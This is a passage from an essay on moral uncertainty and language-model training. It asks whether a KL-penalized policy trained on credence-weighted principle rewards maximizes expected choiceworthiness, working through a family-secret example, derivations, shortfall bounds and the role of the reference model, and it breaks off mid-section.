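# Does a temperature-softened policy trained on summed rewards maximize expected choiceworthiness?

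## Expected choiceworthiness and the policy that training on summed rewards aims at

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do that remains even when one knows all the facts. A person can know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know how much she owes to strangers. A leading proposal, adapted from ordinary decision theory, is that she should score each option under each moral view, weight the scores by how strongly she believes each view, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total.

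People who train language models can use the same arithmetic. They can score a model's answers separately for honesty, avoiding harm and other principles, add the scores with weights, and train the model to earn a high total. If the weights stand for degrees of belief in the principles, this looks like a mechanical version of the philosophers' rule. But standard training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. With that penalty, the ideal model chooses among answers at random, giving better-scoring ones more often than it did at the start, but not always giving the best-scoring one. Does such a model still follow the rule, and if not, does its randomness have any merit?

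### The maximizing rule

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, use "choice-worthiness" for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, all things considered, according to a given moral theory. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, a number between 0 and 1. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is then its average choiceworthiness across theories, with each theory's credence as its weight:

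expected choiceworthiness of y = Σ w_i × (choiceworthiness of y on theory i)

The rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness tells the decision-maker to choose an option for which this number is highest. If several options tie for highest, any of them is acceptable. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) allow the "theories" to be single moral considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. The rule can therefore apply to a principle like honesty, which is a consideration rather than a complete moral theory.

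MacAskill and Ord's main illustration is a doctor, Susan, with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. If she gives it all to the human, the human reaches a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee dies. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee reaches 100 and the human dies. If she splits it, both reach 49. Susan is sure that welfare adds up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts fully or not at all. With total welfare as the measure of choiceworthiness, giving everything to either patient averages 50 across her two views, and splitting the drug averages 73.5. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore requires splitting the drug, even though that is best on neither view, and MacAskill and Ord think that either of the other choices would be reckless.

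Rules that ignore the size of the stakes cannot reach that verdict. One such rule, My Favorite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one believes most. Its recommendations also depend on how theories are counted. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If she then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30%, she should follow the rival, though nothing about the choice she faces has changed. Another rule, My Favorite Option, is to choose the act most likely to be right. It avoids the counting problem but still rules out splitting the drug, which Susan is certain is not quite right.

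MacAskill and Ord's positive argument is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximizing expected value is the standard approach. They see no good reason to handle moral uncertainty differently. The necessity of moral truths doesn't seem to matter, because mathematical truths are necessary too, and a bet that pays $10 if the 1000th digit of pi is a 7 is still worth about $1 to someone who hasn't worked out the digit. They allow a risk-averse version of the rule, provided that the same risk aversion is correct for uncertainty about facts. The discussion below uses the risk-neutral average.

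The average makes sense only if each theory measures choiceworthiness on an interval scale and all the theories share a unit. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the zero point is arbitrary, but it is meaningful to call one gap twice as large as another. A shared unit lets us compare a gap on one theory with a gap on another. Many philosophers doubt that real moral theories meet these conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that Kantian ethics sorts acts into permissible and impermissible and does not obviously supply the ratios between gaps that an average needs. The same entry describes a more radical position, externalism, on which what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them, so no rule of this kind applies. Both doubts are serious. But if we make the assumptions most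 favourable to training, that the common scale exists and the rule is correct, we can still answer whether the trained model follows the rule.

### Rewards in the place of choiceworthiness

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the user usually sees one response sampled from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy, written π. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic three-step method for improving a policy. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's preferences between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. The reward model gives a single number for a prompt and response together. Finally, developers adjust the first model so that its responses score highly on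 the reward model. In the standard set-up, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode, so it is fairly straightforward to compare with a one-off moral choice.

Now suppose there is a reward model for each principle. Write r_i(y) for the reward that response y earns on principle i, and w_i for the weight of that principle, with the weights adding up to 1. The summed reward is

R(y) = Σ w_i r_i(y)

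This has the same form as the average in the previous section. If w_i is the credence in principle i and r_i(y) is the choiceworthiness of y on that principle, then R(y) is by definition the expected choiceworthiness of y. The whole inquiry depends on these two assumptions. They are generous, because reward models learn from people's preferences, which Lambert treats as at best a proxy for what developers want.

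Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, explicitly treat a theory's choiceworthiness function as the analogue of its reward function, and note that ordinary reinforcement learning on the credence-weighted sum would maximize expected choiceworthiness. They warn that the sum depends on a sound common scale, since a theory whose scores are expressed in a unit a million times smaller will dominate it. Much of their paper concerns voting schemes for theories that have no such scale. Their agents move around small grid worlds modelled on trolley problems, and their policies take the top-scoring action. Their setup has no reference model and no penalty for departing from one, so it lacks the gap between the trained policy and the maximizing policy that arises with language models.

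Researchers in value alignment still use the framework. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) define a moral theory as a function from actions to real numbers and give the theories credences that sum to one. They mainly interpret a credence as the share of a population that endorses the theory, rather than as one person's confidence in it. The calculation is the same under either interpretation.

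Suppose a user asks a language model whether to tell an ill relative a painful family secret, and the model can respond in three ways. Response A advises telling everything now, response B advises telling it in stages with the relative's consent, and response C advises keeping silent. The two principles are honesty, with a credence of 0.6, and avoiding harm, with a credence of 0.4.

| Response | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Summed reward R | Probability before training |
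|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tell everything now | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| B: tell it in stages, with consent | 8 | 7 | 7.6 | 0.1 |
| C: keep silent | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

For B the sum is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6, the highest of the three, so the maximizing rule picks B. Like Susan's split vial, B is a compromise that scores well on both principles but highest on neither. My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option would each pick A, because honesty has the larger credence and A scores highest on it. With these scores, B would still have the highest sum for any credence in honesty between about 0.27 and 0.78.

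The last column gives the model's probabilities before this training begins. At that point the model tends to give blunt advice and rarely produces B. The training objective depends on these probabilities, but the maximizing rule does not.

### The penalty and its ideal policy

Developers rarely let a model chase reward without restraint. They keep a copy of the model from which training starts, the reference model π_ref, and charge the new policy for its distance from that copy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

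KL(π || π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The divergence, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would seldom give. In the example, a policy that always gives A has a divergence of log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats from the reference model. A policy that always gives B has a larger divergence, log(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, because the reference model gives B less often.

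The full objective is the average summed reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = E_π[R] − β KL(π || π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. In Lambert's account, a larger β keeps the model closer to that point, and a smaller one lets training optimize more freely for reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without such a penalty, reward maximization can collapse onto narrow, high-scoring responses that exploit errors in the reward model. This practical rationale doesn't involve moral uncertainty, so whether the penalty also has a moral justification is a separate question.

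At β = 1, always giving B earns a reward of 7.6 and incurs a penalty of 2.30, so J is 5.30. Leaving the reference model unchanged incurs no penalty and earns its average reward of 5.56. The policy that follows the maximizing rule therefore scores lower on the training objective than the untrained model.

Which policy does best? One can find out by rewriting J so that the answer is in plain view. First put everything under a single average:

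J(π) = Σ π(y) { R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

Since R(y) equals β log exp(R(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log { π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)] }

The bottom of that fraction is nearly a probability distribution over responses, except that its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β), and divide by it:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

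Replacing the bottom of the fraction with Z π_β(y) and pulling out the constant gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which by Gibbs' inequality is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J therefore reaches its maximum, β log Z, only at π = π_β, the softened policy.

In the example at β = 1, Z is about 458.3, and the softened policy gives A with probability 52.8%, B with 43.6% and C with 3.6%. Its J is log Z, or 6.13. The identity also explains the low J of the policy that always gives B. That policy is log(1/0.436) = 0.83 nats from π_β, so its J is 6.13 − 0.83 = 5.30, as found above.

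The result is old. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the form is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution in physics and the softmax or Boltzmann policy in reinforcement learning. It traces the form's use in control theory to independent work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Lambert derives the same formula by rewriting the maximization as a minimization, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it compactly using the identity above. If there are infinitely many possible responses, the argument also requires Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, ensures this by assuming that the reward is bounded above.

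Dymetman's version also covers the case where training can reach only some policies, as is true of any actual neural network. Maximizing J over those policies is then the same as finding the one with the smallest KL(π || π_β). The softened policy π_β is the target whether or not the network can reach it, and algorithms such as PPO, a common choice for this kind of training, only approximate the optimization. A deployed model may therefore behave differently from π_β for reasons unrelated to the objective. Whether the policy maximizes expected choiceworthiness is a clearer question for π_β itself, because its behavior cannot be due to a failure of training.

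Comparing two responses makes the formula easier to read, because Z drops out. The odds of B against A are

π_β(B) / π_β(A) = (0.1 / 0.6) × exp(1.6 / β)

The first factor is the odds before training, and the second comes from B's lead of 1.6 in summed reward. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the softened policy unchanged, which is appropriate for an interval scale because its zero point is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so it changes the softened policy unless β is also multiplied by ten. The maximizing rule picks B whatever the units. For any β above zero, A and C keep some probability, so the average summed reward stays below the 7.6 that would come from always choosing B.

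### β and the sampling temperature

β is often called a temperature, as the number in its position is in physics. It can be confused with the sampling temperature T, a different setting that an operator can choose when a trained model generates text. Values of T below 1 sharpen the model's probabilities, and values above 1 flatten them. Lambert lists T among the generation settings for rejection sampling, in which developers generate many responses and keep the best, and reports that values between 0.7 and 1.0 are common. Setting T requires no training and no reward model.

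Treat the choice among A, B and C as a single draw. Sampling at temperature T then means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so that a model that has reached the softened policy gives response y with probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(R(y) / (βT))

Lowering β strengthens the reward and leaves the reference probabilities alone. Lowering T strengthens both. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) separates the two effects in general, with one parameter for the temperature of the reference model and another for the strength of the tilt towards reward. (The second parameter goes by the name β there as well, but it is the inverse of the β used here.)

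The difference is large enough to change which response is most likely. With β and T both at 1, A has a probability of 52.8% and B has 43.6%. Halving β raises B to 80.2% and lowers A to 19.6%. Halving T instead raises A to 59.3% and lowers B to 40.4%. Both changes make the model less random, but only halving β moves it towards B, the response with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

Real models apply T to each token (a word or word fragment), so the formula for whole responses is only approximate for long texts. At T = 1 this complication disappears, because the model samples from its trained distribution unchanged. Wherever T is not mentioned, it equals 1.

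At β = 1, a user who asks about the family secret is more likely to get A than B, although B has the higher summed reward. One reading is that the policy is hedging, spreading its probability over responses that different principles favour so that a mistake about morality does less damage. Another is that this is moral randomization, a legitimate way of settling a conflict between principles by lot. A third is that it is distortion. On this reading, the probability left on A and C is a by-product of the penalty and the reference model, and the model fails to maximize expected choiceworthiness whenever it gives either response.

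## How far the softened policy falls short of maximizing

At β = 1 the softened policy gives B, the response with the highest expected choiceworthiness, in 43.6% of conversations. In the rest it gives a response that the maximizing rule forbids. The policy as a whole, seen as a lottery over responses, also has lower expected choiceworthiness than B.

The expected choiceworthiness of a lottery over responses is the average of R over what it can produce:

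E_π[R] = Σ π(y) R(y)

This is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from A to B always adds 0.01 × (7.6 − 6.0) = 0.016, whatever the other probabilities are. Because an average can't exceed the largest number in it, a lottery never does better than the best response, and it does equally well only if every response it can give is tied for best. Dymetman observes that the same holds for rewards in general. If there is one best response, only the policy that always gives it maximizes the average, and if there are several, any mixture of them does.

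For any β above zero, the softened policy gives nonzero probability to every response that the reference model can give. It therefore does not strictly maximize expected choiceworthiness unless all those responses have the same R, in which case π_β equals π_ref.

Risk aversion does not change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, does not by itself require risk neutrality about choiceworthiness, because utility could be any increasing function of it. But if each response y has utility u(R(y)), with u increasing, B still has the highest utility and expected utility is still linear in the probabilities, so any lottery that includes A or C has lower expected utility than B.

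### The size of the shortfall

A policy that fails to maximize might fail by very little. Its shortfall is the average amount by which its responses fall below the best one:

shortfall = Σ π(y) [R_max − R(y)]

At β = 1, A contributes 0.528 × 1.6 = 0.84 to the shortfall and C contributes 0.036 × 3.6 = 0.13, for a total of 0.97. Responses that tie with the best contribute nothing. This matters for language models because much of their randomness is in wording that makes no moral difference.

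| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average R | Shortfall | Distance from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 5.56 | 2.04 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.643 | 0.239 | 0.118 | 6.15 | 1.45 | 0.142 |
| β = 1 | 0.528 | 0.436 | 0.036 | 6.63 | 0.97 | 0.499 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.802 | 0.002 | 7.28 | 0.32 | 1.441 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7.60 | 0 | 2.303 |

Average R rises as β falls, and this is true in general. Write λ for 1/β, so that π_β(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(λR(y)). Differentiating with respect to λ gives

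dπ_β(y)/dλ = π_β(y) [R(y) − E[R]]

where the average is taken under π_β. As λ grows, a response gains probability if its R is above the current average and loses probability if its R is below. That explains an oddity in the table. At β = 2 the model gives A more often than it did before training, because A's 6.0 is still above the reference average of 5.56. A only starts to lose ground once the average has passed 6.0.

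Multiplying both sides by R(y) and adding up over responses gives

dE[R]/dλ = E[R²] − (E[R])² = Var(R)

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) carries out the same calculation, though its β is the inverse of the one used here. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the responses tie, so lowering β raises expected choiceworthiness unless they do. In the example, the variance at β = 1 is 0.87, and raising 1/β from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.085 to expected choiceworthiness. The shortfall in the example shrinks towards zero as β does.

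### Bounds on the shortfall

With real language models nobody can list every response and compute the table, so a bound is useful. One follows from the fact that π_β maximizes J. Its J must be at least as high as that of the policy that always gives the best response:

E[R] − β KL(π_β || π_ref) ≥ R_max − β log(1/π_ref(best response))

The divergence on the left is never negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

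shortfall ≤ β log(1/π_ref(best response))

If several responses tie for best, their total reference probability replaces the probability of the single best response. Aminian and colleagues include this as one term in a larger bound for a procedure that draws a batch of responses from the reference model and picks one by softmax. The other terms account for the limited batch size and errors in the reward model.

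In the example, the simple bound on the shortfall is 2.30β. At β = 0.5, this bound is 1.15, while the true shortfall is 0.32. Keeping the divergence in the formula tightens the bound to 0.43. At β = 1, the simple bound is 2.30, which is no help because even the untrained model falls short by only 2.04.

The bound is much looser for long texts. Suppose the best response is 200 tokens long and the reference model gives each token, on average, a probability of about one half. The whole response then has a log-probability of about −139, and at β = 0.5 the bound is 69. The shortfall in the example can be at most 3.6, so the bound is correct but uninformative.

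The trouble comes from treating one exact text as the target. "Tell it in stages, with consent" covers a huge number of wordings, each very improbable, and most of them about as good as the best. A better comparison is with a policy that samples from the reference model and throws away anything more than ε below the best. This policy averages at least R_max − ε. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities divided by a constant, the total reference probability of the responses it keeps, so its distance from the reference model is exactly the log of one over that total. The same argument as before now gives

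shortfall ≤ ε + β log(1/π_ref(responses within ε of the best))

Suppose the best wording of B scores 7.6, every other wording of B scores at least 7.5, and all the wordings of B together have a reference probability of 0.1. At β = 0.5 the bound is then 0.1 + 1.15 = 1.25, and it no longer depends on the length of the texts.

Data privacy researchers use a similar bound. *DPM* (2023), which presents a method for clustering sensitive data, relies on the exponential mechanism, which picks a candidate by softmax with no reference model to weight some candidates more than others. *DPM* proves that the chosen candidate rarely scores much below the near-best ones, and the loss from randomness again depends on what fraction of all candidates are near-best. This guarantee applies to a single draw, whereas the bound above applies to an average. The proof also works with an uneven reference model. In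 the notation used here, the probability that a response's reward falls below R_max by at least ε + β[log(1/π_ref(responses within ε of the best)) + κ] is at most e^(−κ).

Any guarantee about J needs a conversion of this kind before it applies to expected choiceworthiness. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies algorithms that learn rewards by trying actions, and measures their losses against the best attainable J. It warns that an algorithm with very small losses by that measure might not do as well as possible in plain reward.

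### The best policy within a fixed distance

A defender of the softened policy can accept all of this and reply that the maximizing rule applies only to available options. Nobody blames Susan, for example, for failing to restore both of her patients to full health. If training can move a model only so far from π_ref, then always giving B may not be possible, and the fair question is whether π_β is the best of the available policies.

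The softened policy has a higher average reward than any other policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is no larger. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove that maximizing average reward subject to a cap on this divergence has a unique solution, which is the softened policy at the temperature where the divergence exactly meets the cap. The identity for J gives a quick proof that the softened policy is best. Any other policy that is no further from π_ref than π_β is has a lower J than π_β and a penalty that is no larger, so its average R must be lower too.

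At β = 1 the cap is 0.499 nats. Always giving A would take 0.51 nats, and always giving B or C would take more, so any policy within the cap has to randomize. Of these policies, the softened policy has the highest expected choiceworthiness. Yang and colleagues show that a policy under the same cap whose average reward is nearly as high must be close to the softened policy. In the example, a policy that averages 6.53, which is 0.1 less than π_β, can be at most 0.1 nats away from it.

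This is the strongest argument for the softened policy, and it is valid if the cap on divergence is fixed. But in most training, someone chooses the cap. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target value. A developer who halves β from 1 to 0.5 gets a model that averages 7.28, so a better policy was available. Dymetman reports that some recent work on training models to reason argues for dropping the KL penalty altogether.

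Even someone who can't retrain the model can get around the cap with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the example, this gives B unless all n draws miss it. With 50 draws, the chance of that is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the average R is 7.59. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) notes that best-of-n sampling ends up at most log n nats from the reference model, so a larger n allows a more distant policy. Fifty draws allow up to 3.91 nats, far more than producing B requires.

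The better policies therefore still seem to be available. A person who decides in advance never to stray far from her habits can't later excuse herself by saying that she was unable to act better.

If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the softened policy can't produce it at any β above zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes a related point about a method that aims at a tilted version of a frozen reference model. The method can keep or reweight the kinds of behavior already in that model, but it can't add new ones. In a simplified setting with one cluster of old behavior and one of new, the paper also finds that one recent method can lose the old behavior if its anchor to the old model is too weak.

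That is a good practical reason to keep β up, but it doesn't show that π_β maximizes expected choiceworthiness. If forgetting how to answer other questions does harm, that harm reduces the choiceworthiness of a low β, and the maximizing rule would count it. The cap then stands in for something that R leaves out, as it also does if the reason for the cap is distrust of the reward models. Either way, the defence has to give up the assumption that R is the whole of expected choiceworthiness. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) says that in many practical settings, researchers want to do as well as the regularized policy but care only about the cost without the penalty.

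### Whether J is itself an expected choiceworthiness

R may be the wrong measure for judging the softened policy. The policy maximizes J by construction, so if J were itself an expected choiceworthiness, the policy would maximize expected choiceworthiness.

J would be an expected choiceworthiness only if it averaged fixed scores, one for each response. The score it averages, R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], depends on the policy as well as the response. At β = 1, the penalty on B is 2.30 for a policy that always gives B, 1.47 for the softened policy and zero for the reference model, even though the user reads the same response in all three cases.

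At β = 1, A, B and C all score 6.13 if the softened policy's own probabilities are put into the score. The maximizing rule allows any choice among tied options, but it doesn't justify the softened policy here because the tie holds only at those probabilities. If the scores were fixed at 6.13, always giving B would also earn 6.13, but it earns 5.30.

Splitting the penalty shows where the trouble lies:

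J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + β H(π)

Here H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are. The sum is linear in those probabilities, with fixed scores of 5.49 for A, 5.30 for B and 2.80 for C at β = 1. Someone who thought that unfamiliar responses were worse in themselves could, at a stretch, read these scores as choiceworthiness. The entropy term, by contrast, depends on the policy as a whole, and without it the best policy would always give the same response. In the example, the softened policy's average fixed score contributes 5.31 to its J, and the entropy term contributes 0.82.

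Rewarding entropy conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option. Suppose one policy always gives A, while another tosses a coin and gives A on heads and B on tails. The policies differ only on tails, where one gives A and the other gives B. J is higher for always giving A (5.49) than for always giving B (5.30), so by independence, always giving A should be at least as good as tossing the coin. But the coin toss has a J of 6.09, higher than either response on its own. The sure-thing principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the axioms behind expected utility, is based on a similar idea, that if one ought to choose an option supposing some event occurs, and also supposing it doesn't, then one ought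 to choose it.

Not everyone accepts independence, and a preference for lotteries is not incoherent in any simple sense, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose the model draws C. Before it answers, C is still worth 4.0 and B 7.6, because nothing about the relative or the secret has changed. If the reasons in R are the only moral reasons, they favour discarding the draw and giving B. To stick with C, the model would need a reason to abide by the lottery itself. Fairness might be such a reason in some cases, but J does not include it.

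One way out remains. MacAskill and Ord allow the options to be acts, plans, or anything else that can be chosen and assessed. So let the options be whole policies, and let each moral principle i assign a policy the choiceworthiness

V_i(π) = E_π[r_i] − β KL(π || π_ref)

Since the credences add up to 1, the average of these scores across principles is J, which the softened policy maximizes. But the scores are ethically peculiar, because closeness to an earlier version of a language model would have to be good in itself under both honesty and avoiding harm, with a combined weight of β. No argument for the penalty depends on this view.

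### Other accounts of the same formula

Long before language models, economists used this kind of objective to try to explain why people choose differently when they face the same choice twice. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) studies an agent who picks probabilities to maximize expected utility minus a convex function of those probabilities. When that function is proportional to Σ p log p, the negative of entropy, the agent follows the logit rule, so each option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its scaled utility. The softened policy follows the same rule when its reference model is uniform.

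Accounts of an agent that chooses randomly differ on whether the agent wants the randomness. In the account that goes back to Machina (1985), *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, the agent does want it. Its preferences over lotteries violate expected utility theory, and it deliberately picks the lottery it likes best. *Deliberately Stochastic* explains that the crucial property is convexity of preferences, which inclines an agent to mix options it finds equally good. The preferences represented by J are convex because entropy makes J strictly concave in the probabilities.

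*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives the logit rule from an agent that does not value randomness. The agent wants a particular outcome but must make an effort to avoid mistakes, and it stops taking care when the extra effort would outweigh the benefit. Choosing A or C would then be a mistake not worth preventing. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that an agent who is unsure of its own true utility and guards against the worst case can have an objective of the same form.

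We can't determine from the choice probabilities which account is right. The logit rule also describes an agent who adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Similarly, the softened policy is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise of scale β to R(y) + β log π_ref(y) for each response and giving the response with the highest total. An agent can produce 52.8%, 43.6% and 3.6% by deliberately randomizing, by limiting the effort it spends on choosing carefully, or by maximizing with noise. A moral case for the randomness therefore has to rest on what the penalty represents.

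Research on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited resources, offers one possible excuse for the shortfall. *Path Integral Control and Bounded Rationality* starts from default choice probabilities and treats departures from them as a use of resources, which the agent trades off against utility. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) likewise measures the resources used to process information by relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) derives the softened formula for an agent of this type and notes that the agent keeps its default policy as the parameter for information processing goes to zero. If the KL penalty measured resources the agent really used to think, the softened policy would be the best a limited agent could do.

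With best-of-n sampling, moving further from the reference model takes more computation per answer. Since n draws reach at most log n nats, a policy 2.30 nats away takes at least ten draws per answer, and someone who can run only three has a genuine excuse for missing B. A trained model, however, uses the same computation to produce a token whether its weights encode π_β or a policy that always gives B, so the penalty β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) doesn't reflect any extra computation when the user asks about the secret. Reaching the more distant policy may take more training, but that training happens only once, and the penalty in J doesn't measure it.

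## The reference model as a factor in the choice

If the reference model gave A, B and C equal probability, the softened policy at β = 1 would produce B in 81.4% of conversations. With the actual reference probabilities, it produces B in 43.6%. The scores for honesty and avoiding harm are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from π_ref. Anyone who defends the softened policy as a way of making moral choices has to explain what π_ref contributes. It might work as an extra moral theory, a prior, a way of counting responses, or a veto.

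### An extra moral theory

Taking logarithms of the softened policy gives

log π_β(y) = [R(y) + β log π_ref(y)] / β − log Z

The square brackets contain a weighted sum in which log-probability is a score alongside honesty and avoiding harm. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure to fit a language model to a user's tastes. Its target distribution multiplies the base model's probability by one factor for each attribute, such as "emotional" or "concise".

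Under the extra theory, called likelihood here, A scores −0.51, C scores −1.20 and B scores −2.30. At β = 1 its weight is 1, equal to the combined weight of honesty and avoiding harm. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.3 for honesty, 0.2 for avoiding harm and 0.5 for likelihood. These would be credences only if one nat of log-probability were worth one point of choiceworthiness, and nobody has an argument for that equivalence.

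Holding this theory would not explain the softened policy's randomness either, because the randomness comes from the entropy term in J. Someone who counted likelihood as a theory and maximized expected choiceworthiness would always give A at β = 1.

A text's likelihood under the reference model may not be a moral reason at all, and it isn't even a reliable sign of good writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites findings that human writing is not the text a language model rates most probable, and that the quality of generated text falls at both the most and least probable ends of the distribution. Log-probability also falls with length. If each token has a probability of one half, a 100-token answer's log-probability is 69 nats higher than a 200-token answer's. At β = 0.5, that difference equals 35 points of reward, while the summed rewards in the example span only 3.6.

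A better defence is that pretraining exposes a model to a lot of moral writing, so its probabilities might reflect a moral view. Base models, which have only been pretrained, do represent moral distinctions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven of them for the five kinds of concern in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory whose categories include care, fairness and loyalty. All five were linearly separable inside every model, and later training rearranged this structure but did not introduce it. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that instruction tuning hardly changes how the effect of moral content is divided among a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

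But a model can represent a moral distinction without making the better option more probable. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that base models' internal measures of moral and grammatical goodness are correlated, so what looks like moral approval may partly reflect good grammar. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared how the model OLMo-3 judges options with how it acts when a scenario offers an incentive. In the base model, the incentive added 0.017 to the gap in probability between acting and judging. The effect is small, but it means that the probability of an act can differ from the model's own moral judgment.

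In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of moral leanings in the probabilities themselves. They asked variations of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked 82 nouns by the log-probabilities that pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to them. Llama ranked words about individual agency higher, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. For questions about the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

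π_ref seems to contain something like a moral outlook, but a developer who switched from Llama to Gemma would change that outlook without having learned anything about ethics. Developers usually choose a base model for its cost and performance, whereas credence in a moral theory ought to depend on the arguments for it.

### A prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) instead treat the softened policy as a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution that results from updating a prior distribution on evidence. In their account, the reference model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence.

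Their appendix formalizes this with an event, "optimal", whose probability given a text is the exponential of the text's reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting 7.6 from every summed reward satisfies this without changing the policy, and leaves −1.6 for A, 0 for B and −3.6 for C. At β = 1, the update is as follows.

| Response | Prior | Probability of "optimal" | Product | Posterior |
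|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.436 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.036 |

One can also sample exactly from the softened policy by drawing a response from the reference model, keeping it with the probability in the table's third column, and otherwise drawing again. About 23% of draws are kept.

β sets the strength of the evidence. B's lead of 1.6 multiplies its odds against A by 2.2 at β = 2, by 5.0 at β = 1 and by 24.5 at β = 0.5. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) puts the general point the same way: a strong KL penalty corresponds to a modest update. The mathematics is not in dispute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a common way of approximating posteriors.

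The posterior of 43.6% for B is the probability that a text was B, given that the reference model wrote it and that it passed a test which A passes 20% of the time. It is not the probability that B is the best response, because by assumption B certainly has the highest expected choiceworthiness. The update also doesn't change the credences in honesty and avoiding harm, 0.6 and 0.4, which were used to calculate R beforehand.

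Even a genuine posterior over which response is best would not be a reason to sample from it. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a coin will land heads, and her confidence is accurate. If she always bets on heads, she wins 70% of the time. If she bets on heads 70% of the time and on tails the rest, she wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. In Bayesian decision theory, one uses the posterior to calculate the expected value of each act, then chooses the act with the highest.

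Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model should be a generative model, which should capture a diverse distribution, rather than a policy, which should choose the optimal action. They hold that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, we would not want the model to produce only that text.

This is convincing for a model that writes stories, but less so for one that answers a question about a family secret. In a footnote, they acknowledge that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in tasks tied to a context, such as translation. They give two reasons to care about the distribution anyway. The first is that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, but people can do that without letting a random draw decide what the user hears. The second is that the most likely output is often poor, but this is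 an objection to choosing the most probable text, and B is instead the response with the highest reward.

### A way of counting responses

The reference model does something more useful when one piece of advice has many wordings. Let G be a group of responses that all earn the same summed reward R_G. Adding up their probabilities gives

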